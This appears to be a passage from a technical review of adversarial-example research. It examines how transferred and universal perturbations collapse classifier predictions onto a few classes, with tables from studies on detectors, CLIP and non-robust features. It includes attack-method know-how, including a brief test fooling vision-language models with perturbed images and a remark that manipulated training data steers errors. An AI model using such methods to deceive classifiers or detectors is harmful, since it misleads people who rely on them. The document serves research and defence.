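Zhang and colleagues tested the strict hypothesis that the share of images a class receives is proportional to the size of its region. If so, "brain coral" would fill about nine tenths of the space, and random changes would usually lead to it as well. When they added random noise to the same images, VGG-16 changed its prediction on 42.7% of them. It labeled only 50 of the 50,000 images "brain coral", the same as the number of brain coral photographs in the validation set.

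The dominant label also changes with the images the attacker uses to compute the pattern. When Zhang and colleagues used images from a single class, repeated runs mostly gave the same dominant label, but switching to another class changed it. In a 2021 study, Ye and colleagues found the same dependence when they computed patterns from ImageNet photographs, from COCO (another collection of photographs) and from artificial images of four classes. The table gives the dominant label and its share of the predictions.

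| Model | ImageNet | COCO | Artificial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | sock, 84% | church, 85% | brain coral, 86% |
| VGG-19 | common iguana, 93% | common iguana, 88% | spider monkey, 55% |
| ResNet-152 | theater curtain, 84% | theater curtain, 84% | vestment, 62% |
| DenseNet-121 | carton, 78% | theater curtain, 74% | borzoi, 28% |

The regions a trained model assigns to each class are fixed, so their sizes don't depend on the attacker's images. Three different labels each took about 85% of VGG-16's predictions on different sets of images, but at most one label's region could fill most of the space.

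Vadillo and colleagues got a similar result with speech, using a classifier for twelve classes of short recordings, mostly spoken commands. They computed ten universal perturbations with a version of the 2016 algorithm. For nine of them, the most common wrong class was "left" or "unknown". They then stopped the algorithm from moving towards "left", and "unknown" became the most common wrong class for nine of ten new perturbations. When they barred both classes, the most common wrong class was "up" for seven perturbations, "right" for two and "go" for one. For each perturbation, that class received 77% to 95% of the misclassified recordings. The experiment shows, at least in audio, that a model's predictions can collapse onto any of several classes, so the collapse doesn't depend on a single one.

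These tests don't rule out a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which the size of a class's region matters only along the directions that the attack uses. Random noise spreads over all directions in image space, 150,528 for a typical image, while universal perturbations exploit a few. A class could extend a long way in those few directions from nearly every photograph and still fill a tiny part of the whole space. The region plots by Liu and colleagues can't settle this, because they cover two directions around one photograph. The attacker's training images could help determine which directions the attack uses.

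### Dominance on a target model

All of the dominance ratios above come from the model used to compute the pattern. For other models, the same studies report mainly fooling ratios. A pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-19 changed 54% to 74% of predictions on five other networks. An FG-UAP pattern computed on ResNet-152 changed 86% of VGG-16's predictions, but FG-UAP patterns from the six convolutional networks changed only 13% to 15% of DeiT-Base's.

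The fooling ratio limits the share of predictions that any one class can receive, because a class can gain only images whose prediction changed, on top of the roughly 0.1% that the model already assigned to it. In the transfers to DeiT-Base, this limit is about 15%, compared with 79% for the pattern computed on DeiT-Base itself. For the transfer from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, the limit is 86%, which is consistent with either a severe collapse or no collapse.

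Predictions probably also collapse onto a few classes under some transferred attacks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have the same dominant label, "brain coral", under their own FG-UAP patterns, and the VGG-16 pattern changes 93% of VGG-19's predictions. Most of those may well become "brain coral" too. But the two networks don't always share a label, as the "sock" and "common iguana" patterns show, so only a count of VGG-19's predictions under the VGG-16 pattern could confirm this.

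In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye and colleagues took the VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, kept its convolutional layers fixed and retrained the later layers to classify CIFAR-10. The new classifier was 87% accurate on clean images. When they added the pattern computed on the original network to the images, the new classifier labeled 99.99% of them "frog". The fooling ratio was 89.5%, close to the maximum of about 90% when every image is labeled "frog", since one image in ten already showed a frog.

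This is the strongest collapse discussed here, but the second classifier shared all of its convolutional layers with the network the attacker had used, and the pattern already dominated the features by the end of those layers. The result matters for anyone who builds a classifier on a publicly available network, because an attacker can download the same network. It doesn't show what happens between separately trained models. For patterns with an intended class, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that separately trained models predict that class less often than they do under perturbations computed for each image.

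### Detectors that are right half the time

*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a collapse on independent target models, using a separate perturbation for each image. The attacks targeted detectors that decide whether an image is a real photograph or was made by a diffusion model, a common type of image generator. The detectors pass the image, or a compressed version of it, through part of a generator and measure how well the generator reconstructs it. Generated images tend to have smaller reconstruction errors than real ones. The study covers three detection methods, DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE, each in four versions for images from four generators.

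Each test set had 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images. The attack was 100-step PGD with a limit of 8/255, and it pushed real images towards "generated" and generated ones towards "real". When the researchers attacked a detector directly, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. They then transferred the images to detectors that used another method. The table shows the average accuracy over all 16 pairings of generators. In most pairings, the two generators also differed.

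| Source detector | Target detector | Accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| DIRE | LaRE² | 50.39 ± 0.71% |
| DIRE | AEROBLADE | 50.00 ± 0.00% |
| LaRE² | DIRE | 52.04 ± 4.30% |
| LaRE² | AEROBLADE | 50.00 ± 0.00% |
| AEROBLADE | DIRE | 49.27 ± 1.16% |
| AEROBLADE | LaRE² | 49.93 ± 0.18% |

An accuracy of 50% looks like guessing, but a detector that gives the same answer every time would have the same accuracy on this test:

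| Detector's answers | Real images correct | Generated images correct | Accuracy | Answers of "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% | 50% |
| Always "real" | 5,000 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Always "generated" | 0 | 5,000 | 50% | 0% |

More generally, suppose a detector answers "real" for a share $a$ of the real images and a share $b$ of the generated ones. On a balanced test, its accuracy is

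$$\frac{a + (1-b)}{2}$$

This accuracy is 50% whenever $a = b$, for any value from 0 to 1. It then shows that the answers no longer depend on the true class, but not how they divide between the two classes. An unbalanced test would distinguish these cases. With 9,000 real and 1,000 generated images, a coin toss would still score 50%, while always answering "real" would score 90% and always answering "generated" would score 10%.

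Jiang and colleagues conclude that the target detectors give one constant answer, which they call "deterministic collapse". Their main evidence is a separate test on images of pure random noise. The DIRE detector trained on images from the generator ADM called all of these images generated, and all four versions of AEROBLADE called all of them real, whereas a detector that guessed would call about half of them real. They argue that a transferred perturbation destroys the traces the detector relies on, so the detector treats the image as unrecognisable and gives its default answer.

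The noise test shows that some detectors default to one class when given pure noise, but an attacked photograph is not pure noise. The paper reports the detectors' accuracy on attacked images but not how many they labelled "real" and how many "generated". These counts would show whether the answers had collapsed onto one class, and whether it was the same class as for noise.

The accuracies themselves support the conclusion for AEROBLADE. A coin toss on 10,000 images has a standard deviation of

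$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 0.005$$

or half a percentage point. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the 16 pairings, guessing should produce values near 0.5. AEROBLADE's accuracy was 50.00% with no visible variation, which is what a constant answer would give.

The evidence is weaker for DIRE. Its accuracy varied more than guessing would explain, and averaged 49.27% on adversarial images made on AEROBLADE. A constant answer scores exactly 50% on a balanced test, so in at least one of these pairings DIRE did not give the same answer for every image.

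AEROBLADE's design makes it easy for an attack to get the same label for every image. The detector computes a single number, the distance between an image and its reconstruction, and labels the image "real" if that distance is above a threshold. An attack can raise the distance without limit but can't lower it below zero. Any perturbation that makes images harder to reconstruct will push all of them, including generated ones, towards the "real" label. Pure noise would also be labelled "real" because it is hard to reconstruct.

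Random noise doesn't have the same effect on every detector. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise of up to 8/255 to the test images, DIRE and LaRE² were still about 85% and 75% accurate on the set with images from the generator FLUX. The transferred perturbations have the same limit, so their size alone can't explain the drop to 50%.

The collapse also doesn't come from the source detector. An accuracy near zero on a balanced test means the source detector labels nearly all real images as generated and nearly all generated images as real, so its predictions are still split about evenly between the two classes. If the target detector then labels every image as real, the collapse must arise in the target detector.

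### From two classes to many

With two classes, the source and target models must make the same mistake whenever both misclassify an image, and any failure to tell the classes apart gives an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy is a much poorer sign of collapse when there are more classes. On a balanced test with $m$ classes, a model that always predicts the same class is right $1/m$ of the time. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a complete collapse would therefore give an attack success rate of 99.9%, which scattered errors could also produce.

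A low success rate can rule out a severe collapse. When Wang and colleagues transferred adversarial images from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer, the best attack described earlier fooled the transformer only 31.9% of the time, so no single class can have received more than about 32% of its predictions.

Jiang and colleagues' explanation may not apply to object classifiers either. Their detectors depend on a faint reconstruction error, which a small perturbation can overwhelm. For DIRE, the attack changed this error by about 90% of its original size. A photograph of a dog contains much stronger evidence of its class, and much of that evidence seems to survive a transfer attack. Most of the transferred errors that Ozbulak and colleagues counted went to classes that the target model had already ranked near the top, which would be unlikely if the model no longer recognised anything. However,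 their attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, so stronger perturbations might produce results closer to those for the detectors.

Results for universal perturbations don't establish whether image-by-image attacks also collapse predictions onto a few classes, because the collapse under universal perturbations depends on adding the same pattern to every image. Image-by-image attacks have no common pattern, although the small subspace found by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggests that the perturbations share some directions. If the target model's predictions still collapse under these attacks, the cause must be the shared directions or the classes the model tends to predict by default.

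None of the results discussed so far includes a full count of the classes that an independent target model with many classes predicts under an ordinary image-by-image transfer attack, which would be the direct test. The closest are the top-five lists by Liu and colleagues, which cover 17% to 32% of the target models' predictions, compared with 61% to 96% under FG-UAP. This suggests a mild concentration, similar to what the 2016 universal algorithm and GAP produced on VGG-19, but the lists are based on only 100 photographs.

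## How the attacker's objective changes the spread

The attack itself can also concentrate predictions in a few classes. The loss the attacker optimizes affects which wrong class an image moves towards, so the same target model can show different spreads under different losses.

### Three losses and three logits

The earlier photograph of a cat has logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for frog. The gradient of a loss with respect to the logits shows how strongly an attack pushes each one up or down. An untargeted attack can raise either the cross-entropy or the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, $\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y$, which is positive exactly when the model errs. A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of the intended class, which is frog in this example.

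| Attack | Cat (true class) | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | −0.13 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Margin, untargeted | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, targeted at frog | −0.87 | −0.12 | +0.98 |

Hou and colleagues found that untargeted cross-entropy favours the true class's closest competitor, which is dog in this example. The margin loss raises only the strongest competitor's score, so it doesn't raise frog's unless frog overtakes dog. The targeted loss lowers dog's score.

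However, an attacker can change only pixels, and each change moves several logits together. Suppose that moving the photograph in one direction raises the dog logit by 1 per step and lowers the frog logit by 3, that the opposite direction does the reverse, and that the cat logit stays at 5. The perturbation limit allows 1.5 steps. Both untargeted losses initially rise in the dog direction, so both attacks move that way and end with a dog logit of 4.5, still below the cat logit. The targeted attack moves the other way, reaches a frog logit of 5.5 and succeeds. An untargeted attack can therefore fail to produce a wrong class that was possible within the perturbation limit, and the resulting confusion matrix won't show that the class was reachable.

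### Robust models and the Jitter loss

*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) examines the wrong classes predicted by 19 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks. The researchers attacked each model directly, so their results are not evidence about transfer.

The attack was untargeted and ran for 100 steps, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a rescaled version of the margin loss. The confusion matrix, averaged over the models, had only a few large entries off the diagonal. Most errors fell within pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks. Other pairs, such as planes and ships or deer and frogs, often have similar backgrounds. The matrix was also largely symmetric, which tends to keep the overall spread of predictions even, as in the earlier example of classes that swap in pairs.

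Of the 10,000 test images, 2,471 fooled all 17 of the most robust models when a separate perturbation was computed for each model. On some of these images, every model predicted the same wrong class. For example, they all labeled a ship in the air as a plane. The models agreed without any transfer, so when a source and a target model make the same mistake after a transfer attack, the photograph itself may be part of the reason.

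Schwinn and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks are weaker than they could be because they lead to so few classes. Their alternative loss, Jitter, measures the Euclidean distance between the model's probabilities $p$ and a vector $Y$ that has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. It first rescales the logits, and it adds random noise $n$ to the probabilities at each step. (The paper's text describes noise on the logits, but its formula and code add it after the softmax.) The gradient of this distance is

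$$\nabla_x \|p + n - Y\|_2 = \frac{\sum_j (p_j + n_j - Y_j)\,\nabla_x p_j}{\|p + n - Y\|_2}$$

The noise changes the weight of each class separately, so some steps favour classes other than the closest competitor. Noise doesn't help with cross-entropy because that loss depends only on the probability of the true class. Adding noise to that probability normally changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, and attacks that use only the sign of the gradient ignore its length.

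In a comparison of three losses on a single model, Jitter led to more varied classes than the rescaled margin loss or the Euclidean loss without noise. The measure was a grid of true and predicted classes, with a cell filled if at least one image had moved from the one class to the other. Jitter filled considerably more cells than either of the other losses. The rescaled margin loss never fooled the model on cars or trucks.

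The grids only weakly support the claim that noise makes the wrong classes more varied. A single image is enough to fill a cell, and the grids don't show how many images each class received. Jitter also fooled the model on about 340 more images than the rescaled margin loss, which would fill some extra cells by itself. The researchers chose this model because Jitter had a clear advantage on it. On 18 of the 19 models, Jitter lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points more than the next best loss. On the remaining model, which had unusually low confidence, the difference was 13.8 points, and adding the noise accounted for 10.6 points of the total reduction.

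It is also unclear whether the extra variety would remain when the attack is transferred to another model. Jitter shrinks the perturbation once the attack has succeeded, and its perturbations averaged an L2 norm of 0.19, compared with 0.52 for cross-entropy. Waseda and colleagues found that attacks that minimize the perturbation hardly transfer.

### Random directions in the output

An older method, from *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020), varies the outputs more directly. It draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and moves the image to raise the weighted sum of the logits, $\sum_j w_j z_j$, so the direction changes with each draw. With weights of −0.4 for cat, −0.7 for dog and 0.9 for frog, the photograph in the example would move towards frog even though dog is closer.

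They first tested this directly on a robust CIFAR-10 model by measuring the average distance between the logits of differently perturbed versions of an image. The distance was 6.41 after two steps in random output directions, 0.38 after random changes to the pixels and 0.43 after two steps of ordinary PGD. PGD from several random starts can therefore give nearly the same output each time, at least after two steps. A study that repeats an untargeted attack from new starting points may find little variety in the wrong classes simply because it keeps the same loss.

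The diversity also transferred. The researchers computed perturbations on VGG-19, scaled them all to the same length and measured the outputs of ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images. The average distance was 0.79, compared with 0.07 for random noise. Perturbations from an untrained source network did not produce diverse outputs, so the effect depends on something that both networks learn in training.

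This shows that a choice made on the source model can change how widely the target model's outputs vary. But Tashiro and colleagues measured distances between outputs, not predicted classes. If the logits changed from 5, 3 and 1 to 5, 1 and 3, the output would have moved a long way, but the predicted class would be the same. The distances also don't show whether ResNet-50's outputs moved in the same direction as VGG-19's.

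The paper's other black-box experiments also query the target model, so they are not pure transfer attacks. One of them used source models trained on 100 ImageNet classes, none of which appeared in the test. In targeted attacks with 10,000 queries, the median L2 norm of the perturbation was 27.05 without a source model, 8.39 with these source models and 3.76 with source models trained on all the classes. A source model can therefore provide useful directions for the perturbation even if it wasn't trained on the intended class.

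### A collapse that the attacker chooses

An attacker can also aim every image at the same class. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai et al., 2025) did this with universal perturbations computed on a single CLIP model. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written class names, so an attacker can specify the intended class in words. The researchers had no access to the target models or their training data, and they set the perturbation limit at 32/255, twice the usual one. The table shows average success rates over many separately trained classifiers.

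| Dataset | Intended class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ship | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | bicycle | 94.5% |
| Caltech-101 | barrel | 85.8% |
| ImageNet | hen | 67.1% (top five: 95.4%) |

When an attack pushes every image toward the same class, its success rate is roughly that class's share of all predictions, so it directly measures how far the predictions collapse. If a model labels 67.1% of the ImageNet images "hen" and spreads the rest as evenly as possible, its predictions cover only about 18 effective classes out of 1,000. This is a severe collapse on independent target models, though onto a class the attacker chose.

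The gap between the two ImageNet figures means that "hen" ranked second to fifth for about 28% of the images. For Swin-S, one of the target models, it ranked first for 27.5% of the images and in the top five for 99.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the many similar classes in ImageNet, such as rooster and partridge. Their tests of defences offer some support for this, since three undefended ImageNet classifiers labeled 71% to 83% of the attacked images "hen", 5% to 8% correctly, and the other 12% to 22% as other wrong classes. The paper doesn't list those classes, but if many of the labels were birds, predictions would be more concentrated on birds than the figure for "hen" suggests.

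The wording of the objective made a large difference. Only increasing the similarity to "hen" gave success rates between 14% and 25% on four ImageNet model families. Also decreasing the similarity to the other class names raised the rates to between 63% and 85%. Success also depended on the target class. Averaged over seven model families, the success rate was 69.7% for "hen" and 69.1% for "sombrero", but only 23.0% for "Labrador retriever". At the usual perturbation limit of 16/255, the average for "hen" fell to 30.4%.

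The researchers also showed 100 attacked images to three vision-language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which answer in free text. Only 4% to 6% of the answers named something that was neither the original object nor a hen. Many answers named both, which isn't possible for a classifier when only its top class is counted.

### Untargeted patterns on CLIP

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) also computed universal perturbations with CLIP, but their main attack has no intended class. Like FG-UAP, it pushes the model's internal representation of the perturbed image away from that of the clean one. They used up to 64 CLIP models as sources, with a perturbation limit of 12/255, and tested the perturbations on nine other CLIP models.

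The paper mostly reports success rates, but an appendix lists the most common predictions of one target model, a vision transformer released by OpenAI. The table compares the share of this model's predictions that went to its most common class with the average success rate of the paper's targeted attacks across nine target models and ten intended descriptions. For the targeted tests, the researchers added the intended description to the list of classes.

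| Dataset | Most common class, untargeted attack | Intended class, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ray, 99.2% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ship, 87.6% | 100.0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ice warning, 76.0% | 98.9% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | cheese factory, 30.7% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet | jay, 18.0% | 57.2% |
| Food101 | cheese plate, 16.7% | 79.6% |
| Stanford Cars | Bentley Arnage, 9.8% | 54.5% |

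The target model's predictions can therefore collapse almost completely even when the attacker chose no class and had no access to that model. This result is stronger evidence of a transferred collapse than the fooling ratios in earlier studies of universal perturbations, but it comes from a single target model and a pattern that is the same for every image.

The degree of collapse depends heavily on the dataset. CIFAR-100 and Food101 have almost the same number of classes, so class count doesn't explain the difference. Image detail may be part of the reason, since CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and may contain less evidence against the pattern than a large photograph. The class list also matters. On Food101, the three most common predictions were cheese plate, grilled cheese sandwich and cheesecake, which together received 43.7% of the images. If Food101 had a single class for cheese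 dishes, the same outputs might have looked like a much stronger collapse.

Huang and colleagues' untargeted pattern steers nearly every CIFAR-100 image to "ray". The predicted labels differ between datasets, so their conclusion that such patterns do not consistently steer the model towards a specific class is true across datasets but not within CIFAR-100.

### Separating the objective from the target model

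"Ship" received most of the predictions on CIFAR-10 in both CLIP studies. Xu and colleagues had chosen it as the intended class, while the attack by Huang and colleagues was untargeted. Xu and colleagues' method also reached average success rates of 90% to 98% with car, cat, dog, horse and truck as the intended class, so their result clearly doesn't mean that the models label anything they don't recognise as a ship. Someone who saw only the target models' ship predictions could not tell the two cases apart and might draw that conclusion about both.

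A spread measured under one objective is therefore not enough to show what the target model contributes. A better test would keep the target model fixed and vary the attacker's loss. For example, the attacker could assign the intended classes evenly, so that in a ten-class test each class is the intended one for a tenth of the images. If the source model then predicts the intended class every time, its predictions are spread evenly too. If the target model still labels 40% of the images "frog", the excess over 10% could not be explained by the attacker's choice of classes or by the source model's predictions collapsing onto a few classes. But if the share of "frog" fell to 10% when the attacker switched from an untargeted loss to evenly assigned classes, the earlier concentration would have depended on the untargeted loss.

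On CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues kept a perturbation aimed at "road" fixed and changed the target model. ResNets labeled an average of 14.6% of the images "road", and vision transformers 93.1%. The attacker's objective was the same for both, so the difference must come from the target models or from their similarity to the source model, which was a vision transformer.

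## Explanations from the training data

Three properties of the training images could influence which wrong classes a target model predicts when an image is perturbed. The first is the faint patterns that images of the same class share. If the source and target models learn the same patterns, the target model should tend to predict the class whose pattern the attacker added. The second is the list of classes. If the target model lacks the class that the source model predicts, its errors should fall on the nearest class that it does have. The third is the number of training images in each class. If this number matters most, errors should fall on the most common classes, whatever class the attacker aimed for.

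### Patterns that people do not notice

A classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the labels, including patterns too faint for people to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial attacks work at least partly by changing such patterns. They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this remains true under the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$:

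$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps classify clean images, but a perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class. Suppose that $y f(x)$ averages 0.8 for each of two features. If perturbations can change the first by at most 0.3, its average stays at 0.5 or above, so it is robust. If they can change the second by 2, its average can fall to −1.2, and it then indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training treats the two features alike because they are equally useful on clean images.

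*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines non-robust features for more than two classes. A feature of class $c$ is non-robust if a small perturbation makes it correlate with some other class $j$ instead. This definition specifies a wrong class, which is unnecessary when there are only two classes.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether models use such features by building training sets in which only non-robust features matched the labels. They added a small adversarial perturbation to each training image to make an ordinary classifier predict a chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. For example, a photograph of a cat perturbed to be classified as a deer was labelled "deer", although a person would still see a cat. They trained new classifiers from scratch on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

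| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random intended class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, intended class set by true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random intended classes, an image's visible content has almost no relation to its label. In the last row, the visible content is misleading, because every cat might be labeled "deer". A model that learned only from what people can see would then label clean cats as deer and get almost every test image wrong. The new CIFAR-10 classifier was right 43.7% of the time, more than four times the rate of guessing, so it must have learned from the perturbations.

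Faint robust features in the perturbations may be a simpler explanation for part of the result for random classes. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that these features can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. This explanation is less convincing when the intended class depends on the true one, because the visible content then strongly contradicts the label.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that separately trained models learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes these features should fool all of them. They trained five architectures on attacked images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images. The comparison covers only five architectures and measures how often attacks transfer, not which class the target model predicts.

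The argument still implies that if a perturbation adds features of "dog" and both models use those features, both should predict "dog". The target model's predictions should then be spread across classes much like the source model's. They should collapse onto a single class only if most perturbations add features of that class, as a universal pattern does. On CIFAR-10, the models often predicted the same wrong class, which fits this prediction. On ImageNet, their wrong predictions usually differed, which shared features alone don't explain.

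### Two classes in one perturbation

Waseda and colleagues extended the relabelling experiment to different mistakes. They computed each perturbation on two models at once, pushing model $F_1$ towards a random class $t_1$ and model $F_2$ towards another random class $t_2$. The attack minimizes the sum of the two losses:

$$L\big(F_1(x'), t_1\big) + L\big(F_2(x'), t_2\big)$$

On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, both models predicted their own intended class for at least 92% of the images. The researchers then made two training sets from the same perturbed images, one with the labels $t_1$ and the other with $t_2$. If new models can learn to classify ordinary photographs from each set, the images must contain useful features of both classes. The table shows the new models' accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, where random guessing would get 10%.

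| Attacked models | New model | Trained with $t_1$ | Trained with $t_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 10.2% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 53.9% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | ResNet-18 | 50.1% | 59.2% |
| Two ResNet-18s | VGG-16 | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| Two VGG-16s | ResNet-18 | 63.5% | 11.0% |
| Two VGG-16s | VGG-16 | 68.8% | 73.1% |

On the other datasets, accuracy ranged from 62% to 83% (Fashion-MNIST) and from 19% to 57% (STL-10). Waseda and colleagues state that the new models always did better than chance, but two of the CIFAR-10 results are about 10%, which is chance level. A failed training run may explain this. The two attacked VGG-16s had the same architecture and initial weights, so their roles in the attack were interchangeable. A ResNet-18 that reached 63.5% with one set of labels should therefore have done about as well with the other, and a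 VGG-16 learned from both.

If an image contains features of two wrong classes, models can disagree because they weight those features differently. For example, two models might both give the original cat photograph logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for frog. The perturbation adds 3 units of dog features and 3 units of frog features. Model A gives dog features a weight of 2 and frog features a weight of 1, and model B does the reverse. Model A's logits become 5 for cat, 9 for dog and 4 for frog, so it predicts dog. Model B's become 5 for cat, 6 for dog and 7 for frog, so it predicts frog.

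| | Cat | Dog | Frog | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 1 + 3 = 4 | dog |
| Model B | 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 6 = 7 | frog |

Waseda and colleagues give a mathematical example of how much such weights can matter. It has two classes and many weak features, each with a mean of $\eta y$ and random noise of variance 1. With 1,000 features and $\eta = 0.11$, suppose that model A weights them 1, 2, and so on up to 1,000, while model B uses the same weights in reverse order. Both models classify about 99.9% of clean images correctly. An attacker then reverses the means of the first 500 features. For an image with $y = +1$, the average score of model A is now

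$$0.11\Big(\sum_{i=501}^{1000} i - \sum_{i=1}^{500} i\Big) = 0.11 \times 500^2 = 27{,}500$$

The noise gives the score a standard deviation of about 18,300. Model A's average score is still 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so the attack hardly affects it and it is right about 93% of the time. Model B's average is 1.5 standard deviations below zero, so it is right only 7% of the time, even though the two models used the same features and were equally accurate on clean images.

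The relabelling experiment shows that an image can carry useful features of two classes, but not that this happens in ordinary transfer attacks, because the researchers had access to both models and deliberately pushed the two models towards different classes. A closer test would collect images from an ordinary transfer attack that the target model and the source model misclassify in different ways. Researchers could label these images with the target model's wrong class, train a new model on them, and see whether it classifies clean photographs better than chance.

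In the earlier CIFAR-10 test by Waseda and colleagues, 5% of the attacked images led to a different mistake, so the 50,000 training images would supply about 2,500 such images. The test would also need to balance the labels within each true class. Otherwise, a tendency to confuse similar classes would let a new model predict many of the labels from visible content. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether mechanisms other than non-robust features also cause mistakes.

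Their results on aircraft photographs suggest that two models can make different mistakes in response to the same features. Under untargeted one-step attacks, the source and target models' wrong predictions tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer, such as two Boeing variants. The researchers think that the target model responds to features of one class as if they belonged to a similar class. Targeted attacks led to more disagreements across manufacturers, perhaps because making the source model predict a chosen class requires features that only that model uses.

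### Adversarial images without such features

An image can also fool a model without carrying useful features of the class it predicts. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made such images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. He trained ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different initial weights, and changed the loss of the targeted attack to

$$L\big(f(x'), c\big) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L\big(f_i(x'), y\big)$$

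The first term pushes the attacked model $f$ towards the intended class $c$. The second keeps the other ten models at the true class $y$, which should remove any features of the intended class that the models share. Nakkiran then tested the images on another newly trained ResNet-18. He also repeated the relabelling experiment, moving each label to the next class in the list. The table shows the results for a perturbation limit of 8/255.

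| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked model predicts the intended class | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| New model predicts the intended class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelling: clean images given the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After relabelling: clean images given the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A model trained on Nakkiran's images learned only from their visible content. Its training images of cats were labelled "deer", so it labelled clean cats as deer and was almost never right. Even with ordinary PGD, the new model followed the visible content more often than the perturbations. With an L2 limit, it followed the perturbations more often, at 33.2% against 27.3% for the visible content. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues also report that models trained on their own images relied more on the perturbations. How much a new model learns from the perturbations therefore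 depends on the attack.

Nakkiran's result limits what one can conclude from the source model's prediction. A source model can label an image "frog" when the perturbation contains no frog features, and then nothing in the perturbation would lead a target model to predict "frog" too. This matters less for transferred errors, because such images hardly transfer. Ilyas and colleagues see this as further evidence that transfer depends on shared features. The 0.8% counts only the new model's predictions of the intended class, so it does not rule out other errors, although the second term of the loss makes them unlikely.

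Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. The images are either all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted even the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. It became vulnerable by fitting random label errors, which a model trained on a different sample would not share.

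The two kinds of adversarial image can occur under the same attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, separated them by testing each image on four more networks of the same design, trained from different initial weights. They divided the change in these networks' average output between the clean and the attacked image by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the networks respond as if the image had changed class, while a value near 0 means the attack exploited a weakness specific to one network, which the paper calls an adversarial bug.

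On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, many images with very small perturbations were bugs. Perturbations above a certain size mostly changed features that the networks had in common. This fits the finding that attacks that minimize the perturbation hardly transfer. It also suggests that shared features matter more in transfer studies, which usually allow larger perturbations, than in attacks designed to be barely perceptible.

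The measure relies on transfer between models, so by itself it can't show that shared features cause transfer. As a separate check, Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to the attacked images. Images from ordinary targeted PGD kept the attacker's intended label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for images made with Nakkiran's method. The model returned to the true class for 85.7% of the images made with Nakkiran's method. Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds of image to form a continuous range.

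Non-robust features can also determine the wrong class without any attack at test time. Nakkiran derives this from the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which each training image was perturbed toward the next class in the list and given that class's label. The trained model still classified 43.7% of clean images correctly. It recognised many ordinary cats, for example, because they share the cat features it had learned from perturbed birds. If every label is renamed to the class before it, each training image has its true label again, but the model predicts the class before the true one for 43.7% of clean images, labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer. Someone who can make small changes to the training images can therefore influence which wrong class a model predicts.

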